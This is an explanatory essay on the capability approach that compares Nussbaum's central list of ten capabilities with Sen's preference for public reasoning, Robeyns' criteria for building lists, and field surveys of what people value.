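# Asking people which capabilities they value: local lists compared with a central list

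## What a capability is and why lists of capabilities are disputed

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and to be (their capabilities), rather than by their income or how satisfied they feel. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, now online at The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024). The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it, and the United Nations Development Programme uses it in its work on human development. Users of the approach disagree about which capabilities count and who should decide. Nussbaum has proposed a list of ten for every country, while Sen has declined to endorse any fixed list. Other researchers have asked people in villages, townships, schools and hospitals what they value.

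### Functionings and capabilities

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in village life. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally undernourished, so their functioning is the same, but the one who fasts could eat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the legal right to vote, which is a formal freedom, but lacks the capability because she lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport.

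Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, explained capabilities with the example of a bicycle. A bicycle is a commodity, and one of its characteristics is transportation. It gives an owner who can ride an ability to move about that she would otherwise lack, and that ability is a capability. Riding may also give her pleasure, which economists call utility. Sen argued that, of these four, the capability comes closest to what we mean by a standard of living.

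A man whose disability keeps him from riding might own the same bicycle. Clark (2005), in *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, points out that the bicycle keeps its characteristic of transportation whoever owns it, but owners differ in what they can do with it. An inventory of household goods would record the two owners as equals. A happiness survey might do the same, since the man may happen to be delighted with his bicycle even though he still has no way to get into town.

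Disability is one of the things that can limit a person's use of a good. Writers on capabilities call these things conversion factors. Others include the state of the roads and social norms about who may ride. In Sen's other stock example, bread, the nourishment a person gets from a loaf depends on factors such as body size, age, pregnancy, parasites and climate.

### Why Sen rejected income and happiness as measures

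Sen's objection to using income to measure how well off people are follows from the bicycle example. If people differ in what they can do with the same goods, equal incomes can leave them with very unequal lives. A disabled person may have to spend much of her money on a wheelchair before she can go anywhere, which leaves her less for everything else.

The same problem arises between rich and poor societies. Sen borrowed Adam Smith's observation that custom had made leather shoes a necessity in eighteenth-century England, because even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to appear in public without them. The capability to appear in public without shame is the same everywhere, but the goods it requires vary and tend to cost more as a society grows richer. Sen therefore argued that poverty is absolute in capabilities and often relative in commodities. This is also why people think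 a single list of capabilities could hold for both Tanzania and Ireland, even though a single list of goods could not.

Evidence suggests that the gap between income and capability is large in practice. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, reports a test by Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi, who used a Chilean household survey to see whether income could stand in for health, schooling and child nutrition. Income alone was not a significant determinant of shortfalls in any of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* compares South Africa with the Philippines, using United Nations figures from 2010. South Africa had more than twice the income per head ($9,812 against $4,002), yet its life expectancy was 52 years, against 72.3 in the Philippines, and its average schooling was slightly shorter. Two countries picked for contrast prove little about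 the general relation between income and health, but they do show that a country with a much higher income can have a much lower life expectancy.

In his Tanner lecture, Sen argued against using happiness to measure how well off people are. He imagined a disabled man who gets less satisfaction than other people from each extra unit of income, and asked what various rules of distribution would do for him.

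- A utilitarian, who wants the largest total of satisfaction, sends money where it produces the most, so the disabled man gets *less* than an able-bodied one.
- The philosopher John Rawls judged advantage by "primary goods" such as rights, liberties, income and wealth. On his rule the man gets neither more nor less on account of his disability.
- A rule that aims at equal levels of satisfaction does give him more, because he is worse off in that respect.

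Sen then supposed that the man is as content as anyone else, because he has a sunny temperament or expects his reward in the next life. Under the rule of equal satisfaction, he would now get nothing extra either. If he still has a claim to help, it must rest on something other than his satisfaction or the goods he has. Sen based it on the man's inability to move about. He called the ability to move about a basic capability, along with the ability to meet one's nutritional needs, to be clothed and sheltered, and to take part in the social life of the community.

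The argument depends heavily on the intuition that the cheerful man still has a claim, so it will not persuade a reader who thinks a contented person is owed nothing more. Sen had another reason for distrust, which does not depend on unusual temperaments. People who have been poor or subordinate for a long time often stop wanting what they cannot get. Philosophers call a preference shaped in this way by a lack of options an adaptive preference. Such preferences are a problem for anyone who measures welfare by asking people how satisfied they are, and also for anyone who asks them what they value.

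Sen still counts being happy as one functioning among others. Clark thinks Sen should have gone further, and that the distinctions between goods, functionings and states of mind are less sharp than the bicycle example suggests.

### Why a list becomes necessary

Even if capabilities are the right thing to measure, someone still has to decide which ones. Including as many as possible would not work, because on the broad definition that Robeyns and others favour, the ability to pollute a river and the ability to commit a murder are both capabilities. Counting options does not help either, because one still has to judge what the options are worth. A tenth brand of washing powder adds an option, but few people would weigh it equally with the vote. Getting rid of malaria makes life better for everyone in a district without adding to the number of options they have, since they no longer have the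 option of living with malaria.

Sen singled out moving about as the functioning a bicycle provides, but Clark observes that people may care more about the purpose of the ride, such as getting to work, visiting family, going to the cinema or taking exercise. Even a researcher recording only what bicycles do for a village has to decide which of these to include.

In his lectures on *The Standard of Living* (The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, 2024), Sen separated two questions that every evaluation must answer: what the objects of value are, and how valuable they are. The answer to the second can be fairly vague. Suppose four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. All four will prefer two units of health and one of literacy to one of health and two of literacy, so a planner can act on that preference without settling the weights. But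 the planner must first identify literacy and health as objects of value, which requires a list, even if it has only two items.

Official statistics already contain such lists. The Human Development Index, which Sen and the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq developed for the United Nations in 1990, gives equal weight to longevity, education and national income per head. Sen thought the index crude, but ul Haq won him over by arguing that only a single number could compete with gross domestic product for attention. The choice of those three components means that a country loses no points for doing badly on personal safety or political freedom.

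Sen's writings mention many valuable capabilities, from living long to entertaining friends, but only as examples. Clark sympathizes with Sen's reluctance to set a fixed list, but concludes that evaluating well-being and guiding policy require a fairly substantial one.

### Nussbaum's ten

The best-known full list is Nussbaum's. She calls its items the central human capabilities and holds that every government should secure each one for all its citizens, up to a threshold level. The list below shortens the wording in Nussbaum (2003), *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, to one line per item.

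| Central capability | Being able to … |
|---|---|
| 1. Life | live to the end of a human life of normal length |
| 2. Bodily health | have good health; be adequately nourished; have adequate shelter |
| 3. Bodily integrity | move freely from place to place; be secure against violent assault; have choice in reproduction |
| 4. Senses, imagination and thought | imagine, think and reason, in a way informed by an adequate education |
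| 5. Emotions | have attachments to things and people outside ourselves |
| 6. Practical reason | form a conception of the good and reflect critically on planning one's life |
| 7. Affiliation | live with and toward others; have the social bases of self-respect |
| 8. Other species | live with concern for animals, plants and the world of nature |
| 9. Play | laugh, play and enjoy recreational activities |
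| 10. Control over one's environment | participate effectively in political choices; hold property; seek employment on an equal basis with others |

Nussbaum describes the list as open-ended and subject to revision, but it has changed little. The version in her book *Creating Capabilities* (2011), reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the same ten items in almost the same words.

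The items in the full text each combine several things and also overlap, which complicates comparison with another list. "Bodily health" includes food and housing, and the tenth item covers the vote, land ownership and decent treatment at work. Protection for religion appears under both the fourth and sixth items, and some form of free speech under the fourth, seventh and tenth. So if a villager tells an interviewer that she values going to the mosque, her answer could go under at least two items, and arguably a third, affiliation, if she likes the company.

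### Who should choose

Nussbaum holds that a philosopher can defend one central list by argument and offer it to all nations, whose citizens, legislatures and courts then specify what each item requires locally.

Others think the capabilities should be chosen through an open procedure. Sen would leave the choice to public reasoning and democratic decision. Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher and economist, has drawn up criteria for researchers who need a list for a particular study. Among other things, they should make the list explicit and explain how they arrived at it.

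Still other researchers ask the people concerned. Clark interviewed poor South Africans about what makes a good life. Sabina Alkire, who evaluated development projects in Pakistan, had members of a community discuss their needs and values with the help of a facilitator. Work like this produces a local list, which is a list of capabilities drawn from what a particular group of people say they value. Alkire first worked out a handful of dimensions by philosophical reflection. Dimensions are broad headings, such as knowledge or health, that group particular capabilities. She used them as prompts so that the discussion would not skip a whole area of life.

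The two positions overlap. Sen thinks that the people concerned have the final say, and Nussbaum leaves them a good deal to decide. They differ most over omissions. If a community discusses which capabilities matter and leaves schooling for girls off its list, someone has to say whether the community has made a mistake, and on what authority.

### Terms from the surveys

Respondents answer an open question in their own words. Clark's interviewers, for instance, asked "what are the most important aspects of a good life?" With a closed question, respondents rate or choose among options that the researcher supplies. Researchers code free answers by sorting them into categories, and the example of the woman at the mosque shows how much can depend on how they do this.

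Coverage is the share of items on one list that have a counterpart on another, so it depends on which list's items are being counted. If a village names five capabilities, and each matches a different one of Nussbaum's ten, her list covers all of the village's, while the village's covers half of hers. A writer who reports only one of these figures can make the village's answers seem to support the central list or challenge it, depending on the figure chosen.

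## Nussbaum's case for one central list

Nussbaum agrees with Sen that capabilities are the right things to compare, but thinks he cannot say whether a society is just until he says which capabilities it owes its citizens. In her 2003 article, she particularly objects to his habit of praising freedom in general, because freedoms conflict. When rich people are free to make large campaign donations, for example, a poor person's vote has less influence. A society also cannot tell which freedoms matter from how much people would pay for them. A motorcyclist might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay very little to keep the vote, yet Nussbaum holds that justice requires the vote but not the freedom to ride without a helmet.

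Sen answered her at a public discussion in Bielefeld in 2001. He said that freedom is good in itself even though people can misuse it, just as male strength is good even though men can use it to beat women. Nussbaum replied that some freedoms are unjust in themselves, such as an employer's freedom to turn people away because of their race, which no one can exercise innocently.

This is a good argument for having some list, but it doesn't show that a philosopher should write it or that the same list would suit every country. Nussbaum relies on an argument about dignity for those two conclusions.

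### From dignity to ten entitlements

The argument has four steps.

1. Every human being has dignity, and some lives fall short of what that dignity calls for. Nussbaum takes from Marx's manuscripts of 1844 the idea of "truly human functioning", meaning a way of living that is worthy of a human being.
2. A life that lacks certain abilities falls short in this way. These abilities are the ten central capabilities.
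3. Each capability has a threshold, below which a person cannot function in a truly human way.
4. A government owes every citizen every one of the ten, up to the threshold. A society that fails to provide them is not fully just, however rich it is.

The fourth step requires a lot of governments. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), published by Singapore's Civil Service College, she explains that a capability combines something developed within the person with outside opportunities. A government therefore can't secure free speech or the vote merely by leaving people alone. Threats from her family can keep a woman from voting, and so can a distant polling station. Nussbaum approves of the amendments to India's constitution that reserve a third of the places on village councils for women, because they address such obstacles.

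The fourth step also rules out two kinds of trade-off. A government may not let some citizens fall below the threshold because the average is high, and it may not neglect one capability to do better on another, so good hospitals do not make up for censorship. Nussbaum allows that a poor country may have to set temporary priorities, but she would still call the neglect an injustice. She leaves open how to distribute what is left once everyone has reached the threshold, which is one reason she calls her theory partial.

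Nussbaum's idea of dignity differs from Immanuel Kant's, which rests on the human capacity for moral reasoning. She thinks Kant's view makes infants, people with severe mental disabilities and old people with dementia into awkward exceptions. She bases dignity on the life of a needy animal that starts out helpless and may end that way. People therefore have a claim to care because they need it, whether or not they are productive. This helps explain why her list includes play and emotional attachment alongside the political liberties.

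The argument is weakest between its first and second steps, because the idea of dignity alone does not imply the ten items on the list. Two people could agree that everyone has dignity and still disagree about whether a life without play falls short of it. Nussbaum uses reflective equilibrium, a method she takes from Rawls, in which one compares a theory with one's firmest moral judgments and adjusts each until they fit. She doesn't claim to deduce the list. She also accepts that critics may want to remove an item, and says they disagree with her about the list's contents but not about the need for a list. The list therefore depends heavily on intuitions about what a decent life requires, and it is fair to ask whose intuitions they are.

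### What each society decides for itself

Nussbaum words the items in general terms so that each country can specify them locally. In her example, a version of free speech that suits Germany might be too restrictive for the United States, given the two countries' histories, but both versions could still meet the requirement. The list also gives no figures. It includes "a human life of normal length" without saying how many years that is, so each country has to set the thresholds as well as the details.

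The general wording also affects comparisons between the list and what people say in the field. If villagers ask for a well, a clinic or a drain, Nussbaum can treat it as a local specification of bodily health. This is reasonable, since people need different things in different places to be healthy. But the more general an item is, the less likely an answer is to fall outside it.

People also decide for themselves whether to use a capability. The Amish, a Christian community in the United States, believe that taking part in politics is wrong. Compulsory voting would violate their beliefs, but they can support everyone's right to vote. Nussbaum thinks that a woman who believes in the seclusion of women can likewise endorse the whole list for other women while using little of it herself. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus, in which people with very different religions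 and philosophies accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Nussbaum (2014) describes capabilities as giving people space to pursue flourishing, which they understand in many different ways.

Nussbaum argues against leaving each nation to draw up its own list through public discussion, because some matters are "too important to be left to whim and caprice". The United States does not recognize a fundamental right to health care, and she thinks it is wrong not to. Many traditional ideas of justice gave women fewer rights than men, and people who lived under them often thought this was just. Gandhi and Martin Luther King had good arguments for their demands long before most people accepted them. She also thinks a central list is compatible with respect for cultural differences, because protecting those differences requires freedom of religion and association, and both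 are on the list.

Nussbaum limits how the list may be used. Outsiders may cite it when trying to persuade a government, but she would allow military or economic sanctions only in response to grave crimes against humanity. This partly answers the charge of imperialism, though a critic can still object that a foreign philosopher has decided the right answer before the discussion starts.

### Desire as a check on the list

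In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum places her view between two extremes. Subjective welfarism treats all existing preferences as equally good guides to policy, while what she calls platonism holds that people's desires are irrelevant to what is good for them.

Nussbaum illustrates the trouble with both welfarism and platonism by describing her visit to a desert village in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. The women there were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked them what had changed most, they replied at once, "We are cleaner now." A welfarist who visited before the programme would have found no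 demand for clean water and concluded that the women didn't need it. A platonist would see no significance in their being pleased with the change and not wanting to go back.

Nussbaum justifies the list mainly by the argument from dignity, but she also uses people's desires in two lesser ways. First, they help her find mistakes. If people from many cultures discuss the list and agree that they would choose it, that is a sign that her intuitions are on the right track. If they keep asking for something that isn't on it, she may have overlooked it. Second, desires provide some additional justification, because political principles have to last, and they will last only if people want what they offer. Nussbaum also thinks that people's desires deserve respect for their own sake, as part of who they are.

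For both purposes she relies on informed desire, meaning what people want when they know about the alternatives, are respected as equals, and are free from intimidation and desperate need. She is especially interested in preferences that change in only one direction. Women who learn to read are glad of it and don't wish to be illiterate again. Vasanti, whom Nussbaum met in Ahmedabad, put up with a violent husband for years and thought of abuse as part of a woman's lot. She eventually left him, and by the time they met was helping other women report violence to the police. Nussbaum says nobody could plausibly tell such stories in reverse. The social theorist Jon Elster had distinguished preferences that people form by learning, which are hard to undo, from those they form by getting used to things. Nussbaum thinks the desire for the central capabilities is mostly of the first kind.

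Some women do go back to wearing the veil or staying at home, but Nussbaum argues that they still have their freedom and are using it differently. She cites Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted having stopped wearing the veil but vehemently opposed compulsory veiling when a political lobby asked her to support it.

Nussbaum herself raises a harder objection. If governments and customs shape what people want, any regime can produce contented subjects and then point to their contentment as evidence in its favour. She answers that culture does not fully determine what people want. A hungry person cannot be argued out of hunger, and she thinks the desires for health, security, mobility and the use of reason are similarly persistent. Her answer is persuasive about food but less so about political participation or property, since many people have lived without either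 and, by her own account, some did not mind.

### What she changed after India

Nussbaum's clearest change of mind concerns property. Early versions of her list included little about it, and she treated it as merely a means to other things. She attributes this partly to working at an American law school, where she mostly heard people appeal to property rights to attack the redistribution of wealth. In India she found that owning property was intensely important to women, who wanted the same inheritance rights as men and some land in their own names. She concluded that her thinking had been muddled, and gave property a much more prominent place on the list. She did not become a libertarian, and says the revised item supports reforms like the one in West Bengal, where the state took second homes from the wealthy and tried to give poor people property of their own.

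Nussbaum also credits discussions in India with changes to the item on bodily integrity, although she says less about what they were.

Nussbaum's first draft of the list had no item on other species. She added one because Scandinavian participants in the project insisted that no life without a relationship to nature could be truly human. Some South Asian participants disagreed. They thought including animals and plants was a romantic indulgence when people were suffering, and a few actively disliked animals. Nussbaum concedes that there is no international consensus on the item, and that people seem able to get used to life with nature or without it. She says this should lower our confidence in the item, but she has kept it because she still believes it belongs on the list.

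### Okin's charge and Jaggar's criticism

In *Poverty, Well‐Being, and Gender* (2003), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin charged that the voices of poor women play little part in Nussbaum's list. Much of what Nussbaum has written about her methods supports this as a description. She had a version of the list before the conversations about property that led her to revise it, and her work on capabilities grew out of her scholarship on Aristotle. In *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to her 2000 book, Nussbaum says that she is not an empirical social scientist and that the book is not a record of sustained fieldwork. She calls herself "doubly an outsider" in the places she writes about, as a foreigner and a middle-class person. She introduces the two women whose lives she describes at length, Vasanti and the Kerala brick worker Jayamma, as illustrations. In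 *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she adds that her philosophical arguments defend some capabilities that Vasanti might not have defended.

The revisions also give Okin some support. Women in India persuaded Nussbaum to give more weight to property, so poor women's voices did affect the list. But the Scandinavians got a whole new item added, and it stayed on the list even though some South Asians objected. Those objectors were participants in the project and may not have been poor themselves, so the episode shows more about the influence of region than of class.

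In *On Hearing Women's Voices* (2004), Nussbaum replied in part that she had tried to refer in her work to leading Indian feminists who are both scholars and activists, so that readers would hear their voices. This helps with the complaint that the list is Western, but less with the complaint that it leaves out the poor. Nussbaum herself observes in the introduction to her book that most Indian scholars lead middle-class lives remote from those they write about. An activist may be better placed than a scholar. The Self-Employed Women's Association, which lent Vasanti the money to pay off her brothers, had more than 50,000 members. Someone who had organized among them would have heard far more poor women than any visiting philosopher, though quoting an organizer is still not the same as asking the members.

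Nussbaum's theory contains a more direct answer: she did not mean the list to summarize what poor women say. The list rests on an argument from dignity, and who makes that argument does not affect whether it is sound. But she cannot fully rely on this answer, because she also writes that we would not conclude that property rights or the right to seek employment were central unless we heard women saying so, under suitable conditions. So it matters how many women she heard and how she chose them, and she does not say either in her account of the change on property.

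The philosopher Alison Jaggar, in *Reasoning about Well-Being* (2006), examines how Nussbaum justifies the list. Her central worry is that Nussbaum herself decides whose opinions are informed enough to count. Several passages in *Women and Human Development* support this. Nussbaum says that a habitual preference for going without an item on the list will not count in social choice, whereas an equally habitual preference for having it will. She also says that the conditions for informed desire, such as equal respect and freedom from fear, are closely related to items on the list. So the list helps determine which desires are admissible, and those desires then help confirm it.

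Nussbaum openly accepts that any acceptable procedure for consulting people will have values built into it, which is hard to dispute. An interviewer who makes sure that a woman can speak without her husband in the room has already taken a view about intimidation. Reflective equilibrium is also circular to some degree by design, since judgments and principles correct one another. This is a problem only if outside views cannot change the list, and the episode with property shows that they can. But the change on property strengthened an existing item, and the change on nature added a new one. Under her rules, informants can add an item much more easily than they can remove one.

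Jaggar has also criticized Okin and Nussbaum for unintentionally suggesting that local traditions are the main cause of harm to women in poor countries, and for understating the role of a global economy that the West dominates. If she is right, researchers who look for adaptive preferences mainly in custom and family may miss those that people have formed by getting used to low pay. But Nussbaum does treat Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay as a distorted preference. Jayamma did not protest when the brick kiln paid women less than men for heavier work.

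### Which field findings would count

Nussbaum's book contains enough to work out how she would treat various results from the field.

| Finding | Effect on the list, by Nussbaum's standards |
|---|---|
| People who have never had a capability do not ask for it | None: they may have adapted to its absence |
| People have a capability and choose not to use it | None: the state owes them the option |
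| Two societies specify an item differently | None, within limits |
| Men object to women's having an item on equal terms | None, if they want to keep women subordinate |
| People who can speak freely and as equals ask for something the list omits or plays down | A reason to revise it, as with property |
| People adjust as easily to having a capability as to lacking it | Less confidence in the item, as with nature |
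| The vast majority of people, over a long period, do not want a capability | The item loses an important political reason, though other arguments for it may remain |
| Women who have had all the capabilities choose, with full information and no intimidation, to deny them to all women | The claim that people never want to go back fails |

The result in the last row would do the most damage to Nussbaum's case, but it would be very hard to establish. Nussbaum considers Iran, where women with experience of other ways of life seemed to campaign for general restrictions. She replies that these women are very unlikely to have foreseen or wanted such a repressive regime, and that the regime has been unstable because it thwarts central capabilities. It had lasted about twenty years when she wrote this. Her explanation of the women's motives may well be correct, but she gives no evidence for it in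 that passage, and a defender of the list could say the same about almost any group of women who voted against capabilities on it.

An ordinary survey of what poor people value can therefore support Nussbaum's list more easily than it can count against it. If respondents mention education, she can take that as support, and if they don't, she can say that they have never had the chance to find out what it is worth. She has good reasons for discounting some omissions, as the women in Andhra Pradesh show, but a researcher who discounts all of them will never find an item that should come off the list.

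A fairer test would privately ask people who have recently gained a capability, such as women who have finished a literacy course, whether they would give it up and whether others should have it. The researcher would also need to say in advance which answers would count against the capability's place on the list. Even a simple survey can reveal omissions, though, because Nussbaum has no general reason to dismiss requests for things her list lacks.

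## Sen's case for public reasoning and Robeyns' criteria for choosing capabilities

Nussbaum told Sen that he needed a list of capabilities to say anything definite about justice, but he declined to provide one. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) replied that it would be a mistake to build a "mausoleum" for a final list that would serve every purpose and never change as people learned more. *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005), the text of an address he gave at Pavia in September 2004, sets out the argument at greater length.

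Sen opposes lists that theorists write without any public discussion and then treat as complete and permanent. He points out that leaving a capability off such a list gives it a weight of zero in every evaluation, regardless of the evaluation's purpose or the state of the society. He does not object to lists as such, and says he helps draw them up often enough.

### Why Sen refuses a fixed list

Sen gives three reasons. One is that people use capabilities for different purposes. When Mahbub ul Haq asked him in 1989 to help design the Human Development Index, they needed a very short list that they could measure with available statistics. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze used other lists to study hunger, and later to assess India's economic and social record. These lists don't conflict as long as their authors remember what each is for.

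The capabilities that matter also change with circumstances. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country and beyond. The internet changed this, and Sen now counts web access as a very important capability for all Indians, though a list fixed in 1947 would have left it out.

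His third reason is that people learn from discussion even when their circumstances stay the same. Feminist economists drew attention to freedoms that others had barely noticed, such as freedom from being forced into a traditional family role or from being belittled in everyday speech. People could see that these freedoms mattered once someone argued for them, without any new facts about the world.

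Even people who agree on a list still have to weigh its items against one another. Sen rejects a strict ranking, in which the smallest gain in a higher item outweighs any gain in a lower one. He thinks neither being well nourished nor being well sheltered should always come first. Food comes first when people are dying of hunger at home, but shelter may deserve more weight where most people eat well and many sleep in the open. Sen sees it as an advantage of the capability approach that people have to make such judgments openly. Someone who measures advantage by income also makes them, but uses market prices as the weights, so the judgments go undiscussed.

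Two of the three reasons count against Nussbaum's list less than they might seem to. Her list has one stated purpose, to specify what governments owe their citizens, so she can accept that other purposes need other lists. Sen calls her use of a list for minimal rights against deprivation "extremely useful". Changing circumstances are not much of a problem for her either, because she words the items generally. She could treat access to the web as a modern specification of the fourth item, which covers thought and education, without altering the list. She also describes the list as open to revision and has revised it, so it is not the "fixed forever" list that Sen attacks.

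The third reason is harder for Nussbaum to accommodate. She changed the item on property after listening to women in India, but she herself decided that they were right. Sen thinks that citizens should make such decisions through public discussion, and that a theorist who makes them alone takes away a choice that belongs to citizens.

### The capabilities Sen names himself

One objection is that Sen repeatedly names valuable capabilities and says that some basic ones will "no doubt" figure in every list in every society. If so, a short universal list already exists, and he could write it down.

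Sen replies that he has discussed particular capabilities since his first lecture on the subject, each time choosing those that mattered for the exercise at hand. He never claimed that these were the only important ones, which answers the charge of inconsistency. It doesn't fully answer Nussbaum, because a critic who wants to know what a just society must guarantee can fairly ask which capabilities appear on every list, and Sen does not give the full set.

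Sen and Nussbaum may therefore agree about most of the contents. They would disagree if the citizens of a country discussed an item freely and at length and then rejected it. Nussbaum would still hold that their government owed it to them, whereas Sen thinks a claim loses much of its force if it cannot survive open scrutiny.

### What counts as public reasoning

Sen doesn't give any majority a licence to strike off what it dislikes, because he sets the demanding conditions that discussion be unobstructed and people have adequate information. A government that censors debate cannot cite its subjects' silence as proof that they don't value free speech. The views of dissidents it locks up still count as part of the country's own discussion, and Sen thinks it insulting to describe imprisoned Iranian dissidents as ambassadors for Western values.

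Sen argues that the discussion must also extend beyond the country's borders. He takes from Adam Smith the idea that we can judge our own sentiments only by trying to see them from a certain distance, as other people would. He applies this to rich and poor countries alike, citing the stoning of adulterous women under the Taliban and capital punishment in the United States. So if a village left girls' schooling off its list, Sen could ask whether the girls and their mothers had spoken, and he could invite people from elsewhere to argue for schooling, but he would not overrule the village on the basis of a theory.

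Sen quotes Nelson Mandela's memory of the meetings at the regent's house in Mqhekezweni to show that such discussion is not a Western invention. Chief and subject, shopkeeper and farmer all had their say there, and Mandela called this "democracy in its purest form". But in the same passage of his autobiography, he adds that women were regarded as second-class citizens, so a meeting can be open to everyone who attends and still leave out women.

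Someone has to judge whether a discussion has been open enough to count, and the judge will rely on some view about who should be able to speak, read and meet without fear, which are themselves capabilities. Jaggar complained that Nussbaum's conditions for informed desire were close to items on Nussbaum's own list, and one could say something similar of Sen. He can't leave everything open to discussion, though he has to assume only the capabilities that discussion requires, which don't include play or a relationship with other species.

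The process of choosing a list can matter even if philosopher and public would end up with the same one. Elsewhere in the address, Sen imagines a woman called Natasha who has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities then order her to go out, she does what she wanted to do, yet they have violated her freedom. Sen uses the story to distinguish the opportunities people have from the fairness of the processes that affect them. He does not apply it to lists, but it fits them quite well. A population that receives ten excellent entitlements from a theorist has lost something if it had no part in choosing them. Levine, in *Introducing the Capabilities Approach*, makes a related complaint about Nussbaum, that in sentence after sentence the government is the subject and people are the object.

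Sen says little about how to organize public reasoning. He doesn't explain who should convene the discussion or what to do when it ends in disagreement. A researcher who has to design a survey by the end of the year needs a list before public discussion has finished, and knowing that the choice of capabilities depends on the context will not help her write the questionnaire.

### Robeyns' five criteria

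Ingrid Robeyns ran into this problem as a student. She began a doctorate on gender inequality at Cambridge in 1998 and, as she recalls, had Sen as her supervisor. In *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality* (2003), Robeyns sides with him against a definitive list but thinks researchers need more guidance than he gives. She proposes five criteria that a list should meet, but they don't specify which capabilities belong on it.

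To see how the criteria work, suppose a city council hires a researcher to find out how well its older residents live.

Robeyns' criterion of *explicit formulation* requires the researcher to write her list down, discuss it and defend it. The rule is needed because a formula can easily hide a study's values. If the researcher reported that residents scored 62 out of 100 for quality of life without saying which abilities went into the score, no one could object to her choice of abilities.

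*Methodological justification* requires the researcher to explain how she arrived at the list and why that method suits the task. This guards against lists that only reflect her tastes or recent reading. She would violate it if she simply declared six capabilities obviously important, or if she borrowed a list from a study of schoolchildren without saying why it should suit eighty-year-olds.

Under *sensitivity to context*, the language and level of abstraction of a list should suit the debate the list is meant for. Philosophers can argue about "affiliation", but a housing committee will get more from "being able to visit friends without help on the stairs", because it can act on something that specific. A list with that much detail would be useless in a discussion of constitutional rights. The criterion doesn't require that the items come from the people who live in the context.

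Under the criterion of *different levels of generality*, a researcher making a list for measurement or policy should work in at least two stages. She first draws up an ideal list, ignoring gaps in the data and political or financial limits, and then cuts it down to one she can use. Otherwise she may mistake what is easy to measure for what matters. If she started from the council's existing survey, which covers income, heating and falls, she might list three capabilities to match. Loneliness would be left out, and nobody would notice. Readers who have both lists can see what she had to drop, and the next survey can cover it.

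For example, publishing the Human Development Index without a longer ideal list can lead people to think that development consists only of health, schooling and income.

*Exhaustion and non-reduction* means that the list should include every important capability and that no item should be reducible to another. The researcher would fail on exhaustion if she left out safety from abuse by carers. She would fail on non-reduction if she listed "being able to get about" and "being able to walk to the shops" separately and added up the scores, because poor mobility would then count twice. Robeyns allows some overlap, and part of a larger capability can have its own entry if it is important enough.

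Robeyns counts five steps, though later writers often speak of four. Sensitivity to context and different levels of generality are easy to confuse because both concern how abstract a list should be, but they prevent different mistakes. A list can use suitable language and still contain only what the last survey happened to measure.

Critics can check whether a study meets most of Robeyns' criteria by reading it. Exhaustion is harder to check because it requires the researcher to include everything important but doesn't specify what is important. A researcher who has never thought about abuse by carers will sincerely report that a list omitting it is complete. The criterion therefore works only if other people read the list and point out what is missing, and it is partly a matter of luck whether the people who would notice an omission do so.

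### Fourteen capabilities for studying gender inequality

Robeyns applied the method to her own subject, inequality between women and men in Western societies. She wrote a first draft, put it up for debate and compared it with other people's lists. Each stage can reveal something the others miss. An author who writes a draft before looking at other lists is less likely to copy their omissions, and comparing the lists afterwards can show what the author left out.

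The final list has fourteen items, which appear here in shortened wording.

| Robeyns' capability | Being able to … |
|---|---|
| 1. Life and physical health | be physically healthy and live a life of normal length |
| 2. Mental well-being | be mentally healthy |
| 3. Bodily integrity and safety | be protected from violence of any sort |
| 4. Social relations | belong to social networks; give and receive support |
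| 5. Political empowerment | take part in political decisions, with a fair share of influence |
| 6. Education and knowledge | be educated; use and produce knowledge |
| 7. Domestic work and nonmarket care | raise children and take care of others |
| 8. Paid work and other projects | work in the labour market or undertake projects, including artistic ones |
| 9. Shelter and environment | be sheltered and live in a safe and pleasant environment |
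| 10. Mobility | be mobile |
| 11. Leisure activities | engage in leisure activities |
| 12. Time-autonomy | decide how to allocate one's time |
| 13. Respect | be respected and treated with dignity |
| 14. Religion | choose whether or not to live according to a religion |

Robeyns' list suits the study of gender inequality in ways that a general list might not. Time-autonomy is an unusual item, but without it, it is hard to describe how a working mother's week differs from her husband's. The list omits other species, which such a study does not seem to need. By Robeyns' own fifth criterion, though, a few items look doubtful. A person who controls her own time can usually find some leisure, and respect depends partly on safety and political influence. Robeyns could answer that the overlaps are modest and that each item identifies something the others would make less clear.

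Robeyns then surveyed empirical studies to compare women and men on each dimension, which gave a more complicated picture than the single answer she would have got from pay alone. Women were worse off on some dimensions, better off on a few, and in a similar position to men on others. For the rest, the evidence was inconclusive.

Most of these studies record what people do, not what they could have done. Robeyns argues that this is acceptable when comparing large groups, because researchers can take unequal functionings to reflect unequal capabilities. For example, an individual woman may have no interest in politics, but individual taste is a less convincing explanation if women as a group hold far fewer offices than men.

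Pomona College's *Capabilities and Gender*, a set of course notes on the article, reports a student's suspicion that Robeyns treats men's roles as what everyone would want if nothing had distorted their preferences. The class looked for innocent explanations of the differences between the sexes. They suggested that perhaps some women prefer a less demanding career because it leaves room for a richer social life, and that men don't get the same choice because groups such as parent-teacher associations are not really open to them socially. But if men lack an opportunity that women have, that is also an inequality of capability. The student's worry applies better to cases where both sexes have the same options and value them differently.

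### Domestic work and care

Robeyns' seventh item, housework and looking after other people, has no direct counterpart among Nussbaum's ten headings. The nearest are emotions and affiliation. Bringing up a child could fall under either, but neither mentions the work involved.
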